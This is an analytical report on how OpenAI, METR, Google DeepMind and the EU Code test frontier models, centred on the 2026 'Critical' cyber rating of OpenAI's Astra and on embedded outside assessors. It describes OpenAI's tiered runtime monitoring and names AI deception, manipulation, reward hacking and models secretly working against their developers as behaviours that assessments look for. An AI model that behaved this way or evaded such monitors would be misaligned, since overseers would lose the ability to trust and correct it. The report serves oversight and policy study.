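The framework covers all frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, and agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them. It covers minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if their abilities have grown unexpectedly and significantly. OpenAI can notice such growth only by measuring it, so even versions outside the framework need some quick test.

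OpenAI puts the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a Deep Dive. A model that stays below its indicative thresholds can therefore be released without a Deep Dive. A high score doesn't automatically lead to a Deep Dive either, because the group may decide it already has enough evidence.

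This discretion lets the group disregard a faulty benchmark, but it also means that a high score leads to a Deep Dive only if the group decides it should. The framework's main text sets no interval for the periodic Deep Dives and doesn't require them for models with low scores, so outsiders can't tell from it how often OpenAI checks its negative results.

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasons for releasing the model, with some redactions. That list does not mention the indicative thresholds, so readers may see a score without knowing what score would have caused concern. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, similarly criticizes the framework for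 leaving it very unclear what level of assurance about the safeguards would be enough.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is also hard to test for in time. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months, which OpenAI could confirm only after months of using the model. A model can also reach it by being a research agent better than human scientists, and a test could detect only this second criterion beforehand.

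Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, find that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. The clause affects what OpenAI does after a positive test result, but doesn't change the tests.

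### A template for developers behind the frontier

The first tier of METR's template has two groups of cheap benchmarks. One measures general ability through exam questions, mathematics and programming. The other measures skills more directly relevant to a hazard, such as understanding laboratory protocols and finding software flaws.

In the second tier, evaluators look for tasks that any dangerous model could do but this model can't, even after further training and with good tools. Before training a more capable model, the developer must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the next round of training won't take the model past a danger threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case.

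| Question | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | METR's template |
|---|---|---|
| What is the first tier? | Automated evaluations with indicative thresholds | Low-cost benchmarks with fixed thresholds |
| What triggers the second? | The Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence | Any score at its threshold, or special training on chemical or biological data |
| What is the second tier? | Expert red-teaming, outside evaluations, laboratory studies | Attempts to show that the model can't do tasks a dangerous model could do |
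| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's recommendation | A committee and an outside organisation |
| What does the developer publish? | Scope, evaluations and reasons for release, with redactions | Benchmark scores, redacted capability reports and the scores that serve as early warnings |

The template's automatic trigger and outside reviewer make it harder for a developer to skip a costly test. However, METR offers the template as an example and leaves the threshold scores blank, so a developer could set them too high. METR also warns that the second tier may not be adequate for companies with the most advanced models.

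The template's reference scores show how quickly a cheap screen can go out of date. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on ProtocolQA, and o1-preview scored 73.1% a few months later. The template suggests thresholds below the best scores of early 2024. A developer that used them today would probably send most new models to the second tier, including many far behind the frontier. This is cautious, but small developers may struggle to pay for the second-tier tests.

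### Google DeepMind and the European Code

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework accounts for the time between tests. The company runs early-warning evaluations at intervals, each with an alert threshold low enough to warn it before a model reaches the danger level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model was still below the danger level, but it responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

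The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its July 2025 text, developers of the most capable models run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define in advance. A trigger point might be a certain amount of training compute or a wider group of users. Before putting a model on the market, they carry out a full risk assessment, normally including tests by independent evaluators, even if the model's earlier scores were low. The Code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

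OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It is the public summary of a fuller framework that the Code requires. It sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, counting risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

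OpenAI also says there that some of its cheap tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. As with any screen, a low score is reassuring only if the harm requires the tested skill and elicitation was thorough.

### Astra, from 7 August to 1 September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

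A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It also announced that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

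Anthropic had also treated an uncertain result as a positive one in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards while it continued to study whether they were necessary.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) changed the finding from "cannot rule out" to a definite Critical rating. The table lists the evidence it gave.

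| Test | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known flaws | Astra scored 100% | The model may have seen the answers in training |
| An internal version with 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed recently | Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens, and used two unknown flaws | Few flaws, all in one program |
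| Expert-led assessment of a hardened browser | Astra got from an opened web page to running commands on the host computer | One browser |
| Expert-led assessment of a hardened operating system | Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control | One operating system |

ExploitBench was a weak basis for the decision, because Astra had reached the top of the scale and might have memorised some answers. Using newer flaws reduced the risk of memorisation. But with only 20 flaws, a success rate around 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so the set is too small for fine comparisons. The two unknown flaws are stronger evidence than either score, because Astra could not have copied published exploits for them.

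The expert-led assessments came closest to the definition of Critical, which requires working exploits for unknown flaws in protected systems. But the definition also requires success against "many" systems without human help. OpenAI's examples cover only a few, and OpenAI doesn't say in its post how much guidance the experts gave. The conclusion therefore rested partly on judgement, which the framework allows and which was sensible given the likely harm from wrongly clearing such a model.

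Later results from a related model make the conclusion more plausible. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. The model also helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures come from OpenAI itself. People also took part in the work, so the figures don't show what the model could do alone.

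The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts that did not help the company. It objects that OpenAI both defined the Critical level and assessed the model against it. Nobody outside the company can say how the rating compares with another developer's.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). By then the company had moved on to testing safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at that rate, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time, so the other safeguards, including misuse classifiers and limits on who can use the strongest cyber abilities, still matter a great deal. OpenAI expects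 these limits to block some legitimate defensive work too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Version 2 of the framework contains little guidance on this stage. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In practice, it paused part of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

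Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the duty to halt began and what counts as a Critical standard. If "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger the duty, it began on 7 August. OpenAI described the safeguards it considered sufficient in September, but version 2 contains no Critical standard that an outsider could check them against.

On 18 August, OpenAI had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had dissolved in July the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a version 3 by the end of November, and it still used the old levels to rate GPT-6 Cyber that month.

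OpenAI has changed how it tests models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's development into three stages, which are research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before entering the next stage. This addresses a weakness of testing just before release, since a model can already cause harm while only the developer is using it.

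OpenAI also uses tiers to monitor models as they work. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they detect a possible problem, automated investigators that use more computing power examine the model's reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In the evaluation framework, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group chooses what to do about a high score. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

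### Outside assessors

Version 2 of the framework leaves the use of outside testers largely to OpenAI. If the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, the second tier, it works with third parties when they are available and the work is feasible.

Some outside assessments cover more than a single release. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used past trends to estimate the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months, then considered whether those abilities would be enough for the threats it was studying. Such a result stays useful for longer than a test of one model, but only if progress doesn't suddenly speed up.

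METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, a risk that tests tied to public releases could miss. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

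In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will have access to some internal resources, such as source code, training data and unfinished models. OpenAI connects the programme with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

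| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
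| Transluce | What OpenAI's tests of model behaviour miss | Six weeks on site |

METR and Transluce will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests have missed, much as random deep tests check the results of a screen. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the behaviours OpenAI's tests should capture include deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. All four assessments concern tendencies and safeguards, and none is designed to check whether a model has reached High or Critical, so the programme does not resolve the Dukakis Institute's objection.

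The main dispute is about access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In the copy of the story on HeadTopics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. It also says it expects to deepen the relationships.

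Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these facts about the agreements can be checked.

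In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's publication terms, which are more favourable to the assessor than the access rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

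### Keeping pace or cutting tests short

The dispute over whether automated testing is thorough enough predates Astra. When OpenAI introduced version 2 in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of preparedness, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

Astra offers some support for Heidecke's view. Within a few days, internal evaluations and expert assessments gave OpenAI enough evidence to restrict the model, about four weeks before its release. A company that relied only on long expert studies might have continued ordinary development in the meantime. Automated tests can also run on many versions of a model during training, which no team of experts could do by hand.

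The same case shows why automation couldn't replace the slower work. One of the automated benchmarks had reached its ceiling and might have been contaminated, so OpenAI had to build a new one and have experts direct attacks on real software. This took more than three weeks, while the model's development was partly on hold. If OpenAI had kept to its original schedule, it would have had to decide with much weaker evidence.

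Outside investigators have run into the same limit. After the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers had a total of six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The agents let the team cover more material, but the researchers didn't have time to check most of it themselves.

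By November 2026, OpenAI was saying that greater confidence in its models' safety meant slower releases. This is a change of emphasis from 2025, when it presented scalable tests as a way to keep up with frequent releases. This change does not show that the earlier reviews were too short. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many Deep Dives OpenAI ran, how long they took, and how often they overturned the result of a scalable test.
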